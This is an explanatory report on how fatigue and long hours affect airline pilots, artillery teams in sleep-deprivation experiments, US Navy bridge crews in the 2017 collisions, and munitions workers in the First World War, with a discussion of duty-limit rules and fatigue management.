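A more direct remedy is to let pilots sleep during quiet parts of a flight. The NASA program that analyzed the Guantánamo crash also ran the best-known test of this, and Mark Rosekind and his colleagues published the results in 1994. They studied 21 pilots flying in crews of three on regular Boeing 747 flights across the Pacific. Twelve pilots had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats during cruise, one at a time, while the other two crew members flew. The remaining nine worked as usual with no planned rest.

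The pilots in the rest group slept on 93 percent of their opportunities to nap. On average, they fell asleep in about six minutes and slept for about 26. They then had 20 minutes to wake up fully before resuming their duties, because people are often groggy just after a nap.

The researchers recorded brain waves and eye movements to find brief episodes of sleepiness during the last 90 minutes of flight. The nine pilots who had not napped had 120 episodes in total, or about 13 each. The 12 who had napped had 34, or about three each. During the final half hour, which included the descent and landing, the pilots who had not napped had 22 episodes and those who had napped had none. The pilots who had napped also did better on the PVT. The popular claim that a 26-minute nap improves performance by 34 percent comes from this study.

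Few measures against fatigue have such clear results on real flights. But the study included only 21 pilots, who knew which group they were in, and it measured alertness and reaction time rather than the quality of their decisions. The nap helped only at the end of one flight and did not remove the sleep debt that most of the pilots built up over the trip.

Canada and several other countries allow pilots planned rest in the cockpit under set conditions, but the FAA does not. A team on the ground could arrange such rest more easily, as long as someone alert covers the work and whoever slept has time to wake up fully before making a decision.

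### How duty limits work

In 1993, American rules for a domestic flight by this kind of airline allowed at most 8 hours of flying and 16 hours of duty in any 24-hour period. Guantánamo counted as an international destination, so the limits were 12 hours of flying and 24 hours of duty. The return to Atlanta with an empty plane had no limit, because the rules treated it as noncommercial. The airline could therefore legally plan a duty day of about 24 hours.

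The airline's chief executive told investigators that, to stay competitive, the company often had to assign long duty times and "work everything right to the edge" of what the rules permitted. He said this was common in the industry. A legal maximum can therefore become the norm when competitors all schedule up to it.

Modernizing the rules on pilots' hours had been on the NTSB's list of most wanted safety improvements since 1990, according to Defense Daily's *Safety board calls for improved color vision tests and pilot screening*. The FAA relied on committees of airlines and unions to agree on new standards, but the committees repeatedly failed to agree. The present rules for passenger airlines, Part 117, took effect in January 2014, more than 20 years after the crash.

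Part 117 takes account of the body clock. It limits the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for a flight until the plane parks after the last flight. For a normal two-pilot crew, the limit depends on when the period starts and how many flights it includes. It ranges from 9 hours for a crew that reports between midnight and 4 a.m. to 14 hours for a crew that reports between 7 a.m. and noon for one or two flights.

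Other limits deal with time at the controls, rest and the accumulation of work over weeks:

| What Part 117 limits | Two-pilot crew |
|---|---|
| Flying in one duty period | 8 or 9 hours, depending on start time |
| Rest before a duty period | At least 10 hours, with 8 available for uninterrupted sleep |
| Time off each week | At least 30 consecutive hours |
| Flight duty in a week | 60 hours |
| Flight duty in four weeks | 190 hours |
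| Flying in four weeks | 100 hours |
| Flying in a year | 1,000 hours |

These rules would have stopped the crew of flight 808. Their duty period began at 11 p.m. and included five flights, so their limit would have been nine hours, ending at 8 a.m., about when they reached Atlanta. The rules allow up to two extra hours for unforeseen problems, but that extension would have ended at 10 a.m., ten minutes before the plane left Atlanta for Norfolk.

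Part 117, the main reform that the Guantánamo crash helped to inspire, does not bind cargo airlines, although the plane that crashed was a freighter. Cargo airlines may follow it voluntarily or stay under older rules. The FAA left them out largely because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits.

### Managing fatigue without a fixed limit

A fixed limit is useful because anyone can check it. A pilot doesn't have to persuade a manager that he is tired, and a manager under pressure can't make an exception. But hours on duty are only a rough guide to fatigue. Flight 808's crew had 11 hours off between their two nights of work, more than Part 117 now requires, and still slept for only five or six hours before the second night.

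An airline can try to control the danger more directly with a fatigue risk management system. The airline collects evidence about its own schedules, such as sleep diaries, wrist-monitor recordings, PVT scores and pilots' reports of fatigue. It may also use computer models based on the two-process account of sleep to find duties likely to leave pilots tired. It then changes a risky schedule by adding rest, another pilot or a later start, and measures again to see whether that worked.

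In the United States, an airline can exceed a Part 117 limit under such a system if it convinces the FAA that the alternative is at least as safe. This makes sense for a very long flight with bunks and extra pilots, where a cap might forbid a schedule that lets everyone sleep well. The system also covers risks that a cap misses, such as fatigue that builds up over a legal series of early starts.

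The system's weakness is that it depends on honest reports and on managers who will act on them. A pilot who expects to lose pay or goodwill for calling in tired may say nothing, and the data will look reassuring. An airline that schedules pilots up to the legal limit also has a motive to interpret uncertain evidence in its favor. Fixed limits and fatigue management work better together, with limits that hold even when the measurements are poor and managers who look for fatigue problems within those limits. Part 117 partly combines the two, since it also forbids a pilot to fly if he reports that he is too fatigued, however few hours he has worked.

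### India's new rules and IndiGo's cancellations

Under stricter limits, an airline needs more pilots to operate the same flights, just as a hospital with shorter shifts needs more doctors. IndiGo, India's largest airline, which carries more than 60 percent of the country's domestic passengers, ran into trouble in December 2025 because it had not prepared for this.

India's aviation regulator published new rules on pilots' rest in January 2024. They raised weekly rest from 36 to 48 consecutive hours and extended the official night by an hour, to run from midnight to six. They also cut the landings a pilot could make during those hours from six to two. After airlines objected, the regulator delayed the rules and then split them into two stages. The longer weekly rest began in July 2025 and most of the night limits on November 1.

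IndiGo ran a dense schedule with many night flights and had too few spare pilots to cover it under the new limits. Cancellations rose in November and surged in the first week of December, with more than 1,000 on December 5 alone. The regulator later counted 2,507 cancellations and 1,852 delays over three days, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. IndiGo admitted that it had misjudged how many pilots it would need. It also blamed winter weather, technical faults and congestion. These probably made the disruption worse, but other Indian airlines faced the same rules without disruption on anything like that scale.

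The regulator responded by exempting IndiGo from some of the night limits until February 10, 2026. It also withdrew an instruction to all airlines not to count leave as weekly rest. Pilots' groups protested that the regulator was giving up a safety measure to rescue a company that had failed to plan. The government also ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 10 percent, which addressed the shortage without increasing the pilots' workload.

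In January 2026, the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million, and warned its chief executive. The regulator's inquiry found that the airline had focused on getting the most out of its crews and aircraft, and had left too little margin when the rules changed. IndiGo assured the regulator that it would have enough pilots when the exemption ended in February.

IndiGo had almost two years to hire pilots or reduce its schedule, so the disruption is poor evidence that the limits were too strict. It does show that an organization without spare staff can quickly have to choose between stopping work and suspending a rest rule. Airlines can cancel flights, but where the work cannot wait, the pressure to suspend the rule will be stronger, and it will come when people most need the rest.

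## Military teams kept awake in exercises

An army under attack has to keep working however tired its soldiers are, so military researchers have kept whole teams awake to see what fails first. Their best-known story is that sleepless artillery teams kept aiming accurately but stopped checking what they were firing at, though the original measurements support only part of this. If fully true, it would be an alarming precedent for a crisis team, whose work could look sound from outside long after the team had lost track of the situation.

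### The artillery experiment

In 1977, researchers at a US Army laboratory in Natick, Massachusetts, put four artillery teams through simulated battles. Banderet, Stokes and colleagues described the results in 1981 in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*. Each team ran a fire direction center, which works out how to aim guns at targets miles away and out of sight. A radio operator took down and decoded requests for fire. Two chart operators each plotted the target, a sergeant turned their measurements into settings for the guns, and an officer supervised. The five men did all this by hand in a tent inside a climate chamber, while researchers played the other units over radio and telephone. The script repeated a similar set of demands every six hours.

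Some requests were for immediate fire on a new target. Others were for the team to prepare a target in advance, so that the guns could fire within seconds if an observer later asked. The team also had to apply new weather corrections to the prepared targets and decode reports of where friendly units were. The role players complained if shells came late or landed in the wrong place, but nobody complained directly about neglected preparation, weather corrections or position reports.

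The researchers told Teams 1 and 4 that their battle might last 86 hours, longer than the researchers thought anyone could do such work without sleep. Teams 2 and 3 fought two battles of 38 hours, with 34 hours of rest between them. No team could sleep or work in shifts during a battle, but hot coffee was always available.

Team 1 gave up after 48 hours. Team 4 gave up after 45 hours, at four in the morning. Teams 2 and 3 finished both battles, although Team 3 lost a chart operator six hours into the second and its officer took over the chart.

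### The work that the teams dropped

All four teams stayed generally accurate on requests for immediate fire until they stopped, but they gave up speed to do so. Three of the four took over 35 percent longer to work out adjustments to an earlier shot. The video recordings showed the men sometimes working more slowly and relying more on double checks.

Prepared targets went worse for Teams 1 and 4. Both fell behind with the preparation, so they had to rush the calculations when an observer asked for fire, and they often deliberately left out correction factors. This typically produced errors of 7 to 14 mils (a full circle has 6,400). An error of 10 mils in direction moves a shell about 50 meters sideways at five kilometers. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues,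 reports that after about 45 hours Team 1 typically took more than 300 seconds to answer such a request when several came at once. Army doctrine allowed less than 20 seconds.

The table shows how much of the work on prepared targets the teams never did in the first 36 hours.

| Team | Battle it expected | Targets never prepared | Weather corrections never applied | All target work never completed |
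|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 hours | 4% | 100% | 21% |
| 4 | 86 hours | 9% | 86% | 30% |
| 2 | 38 hours, twice | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 38 hours, twice | 9% | 36% | 12% |

Every team skipped weather corrections more than any other part of this work. One man did them alone, nobody asked for them, and leaving them out caused only small errors. Position reports were similar. The share that Team 4's radio operator left undecoded rose from about 30 percent to 80 percent.

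Tiredness can't explain all of this. Team 1 applied no weather corrections in its first 36 hours, including while it was still fresh, then did a few on the second night. At the 36-hour mark all four teams had been awake equally long, but Teams 1 and 4 had left far more undone. Those two teams had been less proficient from the start, and they expected a battle more than twice as long, which was a good reason to save effort. With only four teams and no rested group for comparison, the experiment can't separate these causes.

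Dropping the weather corrections may have been sensible, but dropping the preparation was a mistake because the team had to do the same work later with less time. A crisis team would make a similar mistake if it answered every urgent message but never updated the plan it would need the following week.

### The story about the hospital

The claim about unchecked targets comes from a later account by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* (1994). They write that the teams aimed as accurately as ever for 36 hours but stopped updating their situation map after about 24. Early in the simulation, if the investigators called for fire on a target such as a hospital, the team would check the map and question the request. Later, without a current map, it would fire without hesitation.

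Belenky and colleagues credit this to the 1981 paper, but neither that paper nor the earlier one reports any such test. Both describe the ordinary requests in detail. The 1981 paper also mentions occasional unusual missions that the researchers added for variety. A request to fire on a hospital could have been among them, but the paper gives no separate results for those missions. It does say that the officer of Team 4, the least experienced of the four teams, was still concerned about clearing targets in restricted areas until he agreed with his sergeant that the men "have had it". That is hard to reconcile with a team that no longer cared what it hit.

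Belenky, Krueger and colleagues (1987) gave an intermediate version in *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance*, a review for the US Army. They wrote that the teams stopped updating their maps and that targets became "simply grid coordinates", but they did not mention a hospital. They also wrote that every team had withdrawn by 48 hours, although two had finished.

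The hospital story could still be true. Gregory Belenky worked at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which had helped to run the experiment, so he may have known of observations that the papers left out. But without a published count, nobody can say how many teams fired on a hospital or how long they had been awake. The closest published evidence is the steep rise in undecoded position reports, which makes it plausible that Team 4 lost track of friendly units.

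The first half of the claim is also too simple, because the teams did not calculate everything accurately. Between the 24th and 48th hours, Team 1 made more large errors, such as copying the wrong coordinates, reversing digits or sending the guns data for a different target. Teams 1 and 4 both made errors that "endangered" friendly troops.

Belenky found a similar pattern in a real battle when he interviewed American soldiers after the 1991 Gulf War. A platoon of armored vehicles had operated for more than 48 hours on only brief, broken sleep when an Iraqi column ran into its line at about one in the morning. During the fight, one or two American vehicles on the right destroyed two on the left, though all the Americans survived. The crews that fired had aimed well, but they thought they were shooting forward when they were shooting along their own line.

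Fatigue could reasonably explain why the crews lost their bearings, but so could darkness, surprise and burning vehicles. The only evidence about the crews' sleep is what they said afterwards.

A Norwegian experiment with 71 first-year officer cadets looked more directly at how tired soldiers treat rules. Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) reports that sleep-deprived cadets were more likely to go "by the book" in difficult moral decisions. This doesn't clearly support the hospital story, because a soldier who sticks to the rules might check the map if they require it. He would be more dangerous where the rules did not fit the case, or where an officer gave him an order he ought to question.

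### Units that kept going

Performance suffered much less in other exercises. In an American study from 1971, which Belenky and colleagues reviewed in 1987, tank crews repeated a 12-hour course four times in 48 hours without sleep, while ten control crews rested for a day between runs. The sleepless crews drove, fired and maintained their tanks without any serious decline, but they became slower to spot targets when watching from a fixed position and missed more of them.

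Twelve army helicopter pilots also did better than their instructors and several flight surgeons had predicted. For five days they flew real or simulated helicopters for 11 to 14 hours a day on about four hours of sleep, and all finished without incident. But by the fourth day, the pilot at the controls sometimes forgot a safety check or missed a familiar turn. Copilots, who might have noticed a missed turn, occasionally fell asleep in the simulator when they should have been navigating. Their job was quieter than flying, which made it easier to nod off.

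Results this good may partly reflect how demanding the tests were. Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, argued that earlier researchers had underestimated the harm because they gave people easy work and tested them only occasionally. Their volunteers spent 54 hours awake handling a constant flow of messages like those at a military headquarters. According to the 1987 review, performance stayed near its starting level for 18 hours, fell to about 70 percent during the first night, and then barely changed until the second night, when it fell to about 40 percent. A crisis manager could therefore get through the day after a sleepless night without seeming to get worse, and then decline sharply on the second night.

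The British army compared different amounts of sleep in an exercise with three platoons of paratroopers. Experienced officers judged the platoon with no sleep to be ineffective after three nights. The one that slept an hour and a half a night lasted six days, and the one that slept three hours was still effective when the exercise ended after nine. In all three platoons, the men eventually neglected to plan their patrols, change their socks and eat properly.

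The platoon with an hour and a half of sleep had an excellent leader, a sergeant or corporal with long combat experience, and more than half his men finished the six days. They still did worse than the platoon that slept for three hours under an indifferent leader. This suggests that good leadership can keep tired people going without making them as capable as people who have slept more. But each schedule had only one platoon, and the officers who judged them almost certainly noticed which men had not slept.

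In a second British exercise, soldiers went 90 hours without sleep and then had four hours of sleep a night for six days. After 72 hours awake, their scores on mental tests had dropped to 35 percent of normal. Scores recovered to 60 percent after the first four-hour sleep and 80 percent after the third, then stayed above 80 percent. The laboratory studies of short nights showed that four hours a night is a poor long-term plan, but it is far better than no sleep when a team has already stayed up too long.

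### The people in charge sleep least

Armies also run exercises in which soldiers can sleep when their duties allow. Researchers from Walter Reed measured sleep during 14-day exercises in the California desert and found that it fell steadily as rank rose. Members of squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night. People at the battalion and brigade headquarters, which command hundreds or thousands of soldiers, averaged little more than four.

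According to Belenky and colleagues, the junior soldiers improved during the exercise, while by the end the senior ones were "droning", army slang for carrying on mechanically with little grasp of the situation. The juniors may have improved only because they had more to learn. The difference in sleep between the two groups is better evidence, and it is an obvious danger in any organization where every hard question goes up to the same few people.

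Commanders sometimes told Belenky and his colleagues that a four-hour nap had left them feeling no better. They typically said they had slept in a corner of the operations center, among radios and people talking. The researchers suspect that the noise kept rousing the commanders' brains without fully waking them, though nobody recorded their brain activity. Whether or not that explanation is right, a comfortable place to sleep, out of earshot of the work, is a simple precaution.

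### Why tired colleagues are a weak check

A fire direction center has checks at almost every stage. The two chart operators compare their measurements, people read information back to each other, and the sergeant and officer should spot any large error. During the experiment these checks caught many mistakes, but they worked less well as the whole team tired.

Suppose, for example, that a rested person makes a serious error in 2 percent of calculations, and a rested colleague who checks them misses one error in ten. Then 0.2 percent of calculations go out wrong. If tiredness doubles the first person's error rate but the colleague is still rested, the figure rises to 0.4 percent. If the colleague is tired too and misses one error in five, it rises to 0.8 percent, four times the original.

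This calculation assumes that the two people fail independently. If both have been awake since the same morning, they are likely to be at their worst in the same early hours, so the true figure would probably be higher. The calculation also ignores that tired people may check more carefully because they don't trust themselves, as some airline crews seemed to do in the simulator.

Checks also take longer when there are more errors to find. In Team 4, one chart operator's chance of plotting a target inaccurately rose from 8 to 36 percent. The other operator stayed more precise, so their results often disagreed. Each time, the officer and both operators had to sort out the difference while the sergeant waited. The check caught errors, but it took time that the team needed for its growing backlog, and the backlog led the team to rush more calculations.

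People who work together can also lower their standards together. For the first 30 hours, Team 4's two chart operators left exactly the same share of targets unplotted, which Banderet and colleagues took as a sign of social influence. The sergeant worked only on the targets that the slower operator had finished. None of the three would have looked careless to the others, but someone who had just come on duty might have asked why so many targets were missing.

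Teams also talked less as they tired. Banderet and colleagues counted everything that three of the teams said during quiet spells, and in each team the amount eventually fell to about half its peak. Before the backlog began to grow in Teams 1 and 4, standard messages about the task took up more of the conversation, probably because the men were already using their breaks to catch up. Later these messages became rarer even though more work remained. Working through every break may therefore be an earlier warning sign for managers than missed deadlines, although this pattern comes from only two teams.

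Colleagues noticed when someone was close to collapse. Team 1's officer withdrew the whole team after a very sleepy chart operator decided to stop, and Team 4's sergeant prompted his exhausted officer to end the battle. Smaller failures are harder for an equally tired colleague to see. Staggered sleep would have put a fresher person on some of the checks, but the researchers ruled out shifts, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

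## The US Navy collisions of 2017

US Navy crews were short of sleep even on ordinary peacetime voyages. On June 17, 2017, the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven of its sailors died. On August 21, the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Investigators found that people on both bridges were tired, but they also found poor training and bad decisions by commanders.

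### The Fitzgerald

The Fitzgerald left its base at Yokosuka late on the morning of June 16. The crew loaded ammunition that afternoon, then practiced with helicopters and small boats until about eleven at night. The ship then headed south across busy coastal shipping routes.

A new watch had taken over at ten. The officer of the deck was in charge on the bridge. In the combat information center, a room inside the ship, other sailors followed nearby vessels by radar and camera and were supposed to report them to her. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) gives the rest that key people had before the watch:

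| Person | Rest before the watch |
|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | One-hour nap, after getting up at 4 a.m. |
| Her deputy on the bridge | One-hour nap, after working since 7 a.m. |
| Head of the combat information center | None |
| Coordinator for tracking nearby ships | 3.5 hours of sleep, after about 7 the night before |

The camera operator was so tired that he was falling asleep, and his supervisor made him stand up.

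At 1:08 a.m., the officer of the deck noticed two ships on her radar about 12 miles ahead to the right. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its right must keep clear by turning or slowing down early. She had 22 minutes to do so. The captain had ordered her to call him about any ship due to pass within three miles. She had called him at 12:33 about an earlier group, but she did not call again. The NTSB thought she should have called at least three more times.

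When the nearer ship, the ACX Crystal, was about four miles away, the radar predicted that it would pass 1,500 yards behind the Fitzgerald. The officer of the deck was comfortable with that and planned to tell the captain afterwards. Her deputy looked through large binoculars and advised her to slow down, but she thought that would make things worse. She considered turning right to pass behind both ships, but worried about heading toward land, which was more than eight miles away.

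At 1:22, someone ordered a small turn to the right, and investigators never learned why. The NTSB calculated that without that turn, the Fitzgerald would have crossed about 1,000 yards ahead of the Crystal. About a minute before the collision, the officer of the deck realized that the ships would not clear each other. She ordered a hard right turn, canceled it, and then ordered a hard left turn at top speed.

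The combat information center gave her almost no help, and its crew hardly spoke to the bridge team. Several people in the center told investigators that no ship had come close enough to track, but the Fitzgerald's electronic chart showed many that had. The camera operator had seen at least 80 vessels. The coordinator's radar screen was cluttered, yet neither he nor his assistant switched to the ship's other radar.

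The NTSB concluded that several people on watch were probably acutely fatigued and that this made them slower to recognize the danger. That is plausible, since the officer of the deck had been awake for more than 21 hours except for a nap. But the coordinator, who had slept far more, also missed the Crystal.

The Crystal's watch officer is another reason for caution, because he also acted too late despite having had a good chance to rest. He had just had nine hours off duty, and 12.5 in the previous 24. He saw the destroyer about three miles away and later flashed a lamp at it, but he never had his radar calculate its course, and he started to turn only about a minute before the collision. His hours off duty don't show how long he slept, and he had a harder job, because the Fitzgerald's design gave it a small radar image and it was not broadcasting its position.

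Inexperience may explain as much as fatigue does. The Fitzgerald had spent most of 2016 in a shipyard, so its crew had little recent practice at sea. The officer of the deck had passed a test on the collision rules but did not apply them. Nobody briefed the watch on the busy shipping routes ahead, and the captain did not leave a more senior officer on the bridge.

Some of the clearest signs of fatigue came from people who were not on watch. Before going to bed, the captain doubled the distance the ship could stray from its planned track before the officer of the deck had to call him. He wanted to "get a little more sleep before the next day". His second-in-command did not trust the officer of the deck but had not told the captain. When investigators asked the second-in-command why he hadn't stayed up, he said he had been tired and was thinking about the drills at six in the morning rather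 than the hours before them.

It was reasonable for both men to sleep, but it was a mistake to leave an inexperienced team without a rested senior officer to supervise it. The same could happen in any crisis team whose leaders are too tired to stay up and have nobody to replace them.

### The John S. McCain

Just after 5:20 a.m. on August 21, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain did not want one sailor to have to handle both steering and speed, so he ordered the crew to move the engine controls to a second console. While doing this on a touch screen, a sailor moved steering control as well. The helmsman's console no longer steered the ship, and the crew thought the steering had failed.

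The ship began to turn left. The crew tried to slow it, but they had moved only the left engine's control to the second console, so the right engine kept its speed and turned the ship further left. Professional Mariner reports that control of the steering then switched back and forth between the bridge and a station at the stern for 26 seconds. The crew regained control on the bridge less than a minute before the collision, too late to avoid it.

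A large red button would have returned the steering to the main console. Nobody pressed it, because the crew believed it sent control to the stern. The crew also did not warn nearby ships by radio.

The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24 hours. The sailor at the second console said he had not slept that night, and the officer giving steering orders had slept three hours. The captain had slept five hours and his second-in-command four, and both described their sleep as poor.

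Fatigue probably made it harder for the crew to work out in less than four minutes what had gone wrong, but even a fully rested sailor who misunderstood a button would have had no reason to press it. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The board also thought the design of the touch screens had made the mistake more likely, and the Navy later decided to replace them with mechanical controls.

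The Navy's own investigators put more blame on the McCain's captain. According to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), he ignored advice from three senior officers to call up early the special team for navigating confined waters. Nobody on the bridge, including him, had been properly trained to use the console when steering failed. The evidence that fatigue contributed is therefore weaker for the McCain collision than for the Fitzgerald collision, even though we know more about how little the McCain's bridge crew had slept.

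### Smaller crews and longer weeks

A month before the first collision, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the Navy might be overworking its crews. According to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), the Navy cut crew sizes between 2003 and 2012 to save money, under a policy it called optimal manning. Higher maintenance costs then offset the savings.

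The Navy decides how many sailors a ship needs by dividing its estimated workload by a standard working week. *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors, government watchdog report says* (Navy Times, 2017) reports that the Navy raised that week from 67 hours to 70 during the cuts. The Navy kept the 70-hour week when it restored some of the posts. On paper, a ship with enough work for 300 sailors at 67 hours needs only 287 at 70, although its workload is the same.

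A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when the Navy's plans allowed for 81. They spent 90 of those hours on productive work instead of the planned 70. In *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors*, a 2017 Military.com article, Navy Secretary Richard Spencer objected that sailors had reported their own hours and had probably counted meals as work. His concern about self-reports was fair, but if meals took two hours a day, the total without them would still be 94 hours, well over the 81 allowed.

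An empty post makes this worse. If the remaining crew share the missing sailors' work equally, then:

Hours per sailor = 70 ÷ (1 − share of posts empty)

With 8 percent of posts empty, a 70-hour week becomes 76 hours. With 15 percent empty, it becomes 82.

The extra work falls mostly on the few people qualified to do it. Someone has to fill each watch position day and night, which takes 168 hours a week. Four qualified sailors sharing a position would each stand watch for 42 hours. If one left, the other three would each stand watch for 56 hours, on top of their maintenance, paperwork and drills. The Fitzgerald's crew added a fourth team for a position only when they had enough qualified people.

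But empty posts cannot fully explain what happened on the Fitzgerald that night. The ship had 93.6 percent of its intended crew, close to the Navy's target of 95 percent, though it fell further short on experience and training, at 88.1 percent against a target of 92. The previous day's packed schedule probably did more than empty posts to keep the crew from sleeping, and the NTSB thought such schedules were normal for ships based in Japan.

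Busy schedules also left less time for training. GAO found that the share of expired warfare certifications on ships based overseas had risen more than fivefold in about two years. Fatigue and poor training, which investigators list as separate causes, can both result from giving a crew more work than it has time for.

### Watches tied to the 24-hour day

The schedule on the Fitzgerald divided the day into five watches, four of five hours and one of four. A team that worked from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. would next work from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., and then from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. the following day. Because its watches started 20 and then 19 hours apart, sailors had to keep moving their sleep to fit a day several hours shorter than their bodies were used to.

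The alternative is a fixed schedule, in which each person stands watch and sleeps at the same hours every day. In one version, sailors stand watch for three hours and then have nine hours off. A sailor might stand watch from midnight to three and from noon to three, and could sleep at the same time each morning or evening. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), the Naval Postgraduate School's specialists in crew endurance recommend this version as the most effective for managing fatigue.

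The Navy recommended fixed schedules in 2013 but did not require them until after the collisions. By 2020, GAO estimated that nearly 90 percent of surface-ship officers had worked a fixed schedule on their latest deployment.

Officers still slept very little. GAO estimated that only 14 percent got at least seven hours a day and 67 percent got five or less. These estimates are based on 143 recently deployed officers, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Only 41 percent of the officers GAO contacted gave usable answers, and exhausted officers may have been more likely to reply because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. The Navy's own survey that year, with more than 10,000 responses, found similarly short sleep, averaging 5.4 hours. Unlike GAO's survey, it did not use a representative sample, so it offers some support for GAO's estimates but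 does not confirm them.

A fixed schedule addresses when people sleep, but it cannot give them more time to sleep. In the Navy's survey, sailors spent 69 percent of their waking time working. For someone who sleeps 5.4 hours a day and is awake for 18.6, that is about 12.8 hours of work a day, or 90 a week. This matches the 2014 study, although the two surveys may have defined work differently.

This leaves about 11 hours a day without work, which in principle is enough for a good night's sleep. But sailors named required meetings and drills, along with their workload, as the main obstacles to sleep. A 9 a.m. meeting can cut short the only long rest of a sailor who came off watch at 3 a.m. Some sailors probably also stay up because they have no other time to themselves.

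### What the new rules changed

In November 2017, the Navy issued a fatigue policy for its surface ships. It required fixed schedules and told captains to consider at least seven hours' sleep, a 12-hour limit on the working day and an eight-hour limit on continuous work. GAO's survey suggests that 88 percent of officers worked days not limited to 12 hours, and 82 percent worked shifts not limited to eight.

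The Navy therefore carried out the part of the policy that rearranged the work, but mostly not the parts that would have reduced it. A captain can change the watch schedule without canceling anything, but to give everyone seven hours of sleep, he may have to drop a drill that his superiors expect or leave equipment unrepaired. Unlike the limits on airline pilots' hours, which can ground a plane, these guidelines could not keep a ship in port.

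In December 2020, the Navy told captains to follow the guidelines rather than consider them. It raised the minimum sleep to 7.5 hours but dropped the limit on continuous work.

After the McCain collision, the NTSB recommended that the Navy adopt the rest rules for merchant crews, which require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any week. The Navy instead promised sailors 87 hours off duty a week, and the NTSB accepted this in April 2020. The new standard is more generous than the merchant one, but it still allows 81 hours on duty a week, the same limit the Navy had planned for in 2014, when crews exceeded it by 27 hours a week.

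Captains also had little information about who was tired. Roughly every three years, Navy inspectors checked whether a ship had fatigue practices, but not whether the crew were sleeping. In September 2022, the Navy ordered ships to collect data on fatigue regularly. It had also begun to test wrist-worn sleep trackers, but could not expand the trials for lack of dedicated funding. According to GAO, by January 2026 the Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a plan for funding and introducing a fatigue management system by September 2027.

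Progress on the causes of fatigue has been just as slow. A Navy survey in 2022 found that the two main causes of poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy expects to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. In September 2025, it also reported efforts to cut paperwork, and it extended its rest policy to aircraft carrier crews.

Staffing figures are harder to interpret. GAO found that the average shortfall of enlisted sailors on surface ships grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020. Some of that growth may reflect more honest accounting, because the Navy had raised its official crew requirements for several types of ship, including destroyers. When requirements rise, the shortfall can grow even if ships gain sailors. In Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023), the Navy said that its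 surface ships carried 14 more sailors on average than in the summer of 2017. Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* reported that the Navy was still missing nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors across its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines in late 2023.

It is unclear whether crews sleep more now than in 2020, when the average was 5.4 hours. GAO's updates up to January 2026 list which of its recommendations the Navy has carried out but give no newer average. GAO still considers its recommendation to address the causes of fatigue unfulfilled, and says that the Navy must fill its empty posts and replace the mattresses on all its ships to meet it.

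## Months of long working weeks

Navy crews both worked long weeks and slept badly, so evidence from them can't show what long hours do to people who sleep enough. Some of the best evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The factory records don't cover sleep, but they show how much people produced in weeks of very different lengths.

### Output in the munitions factories

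When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war material, and men in those factories commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee on the health of munitions workers later sent investigators to compare hours with output. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalyzed their figures with modern statistical methods.

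His main data come from a large factory in the English Midlands, where the physiologist H. M. Vernon followed four groups for up to a year: 100 women who shaped fuze bodies on lathes, 40 women who cut screw threads, 56 men and 15 youths. Each of the 122 data points gives one group's average hours and output for one week. The weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours, counting only time spent working. Most of the workers earned a fixed sum per piece, so the factory had good reason to count the pieces carefully. The workers didn't know that anyone would study the results.

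Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each further hour added less. If h is the number of hours above 49, Pencavel's fitted curve is:

Output above the 49-hour level = 126 × h − 4.53 × h²

In Vernon's output index, an hour below the threshold adds about 126 units. One more hour adds only half as much in a 56-hour week and about a fifth as much in a 60-hour week. The curve peaks at 63 hours and then falls. It gives about 660 units of extra output at 56 hours and about 650 at 70, so the last 14 hours of a 70-hour week added nothing.

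The peak is less certain than the slowdown. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* notes that there are few data at the longest hours, with only about 19 of the 122 weeks longer than 61 hours. The hours were also not assigned at random. Workers who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the figures, so the curve describes those who best tolerated the long weeks and may understate the harm.

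One group showed no slowdown. Among 43 women doing what an investigator called the hardest job in shell-making, output rose almost in proportion to hours across working weeks of 25 to 63 hours. But more than half worked 45 hours a week or less, so there were fewer long weeks in which a decline could appear. All the women also had one day off every week.

### A day of rest

The day off seems to have mattered a lot. For the same weekly hours, output was about 10 percent lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. The wartime committee had already concluded that "seven days' labour only produces six days' output". When Pencavel adds Sunday work to his equation, output peaks at 68 hours a week instead of 63, which suggests that part of the apparent harm of long hours came from the missing day of rest.

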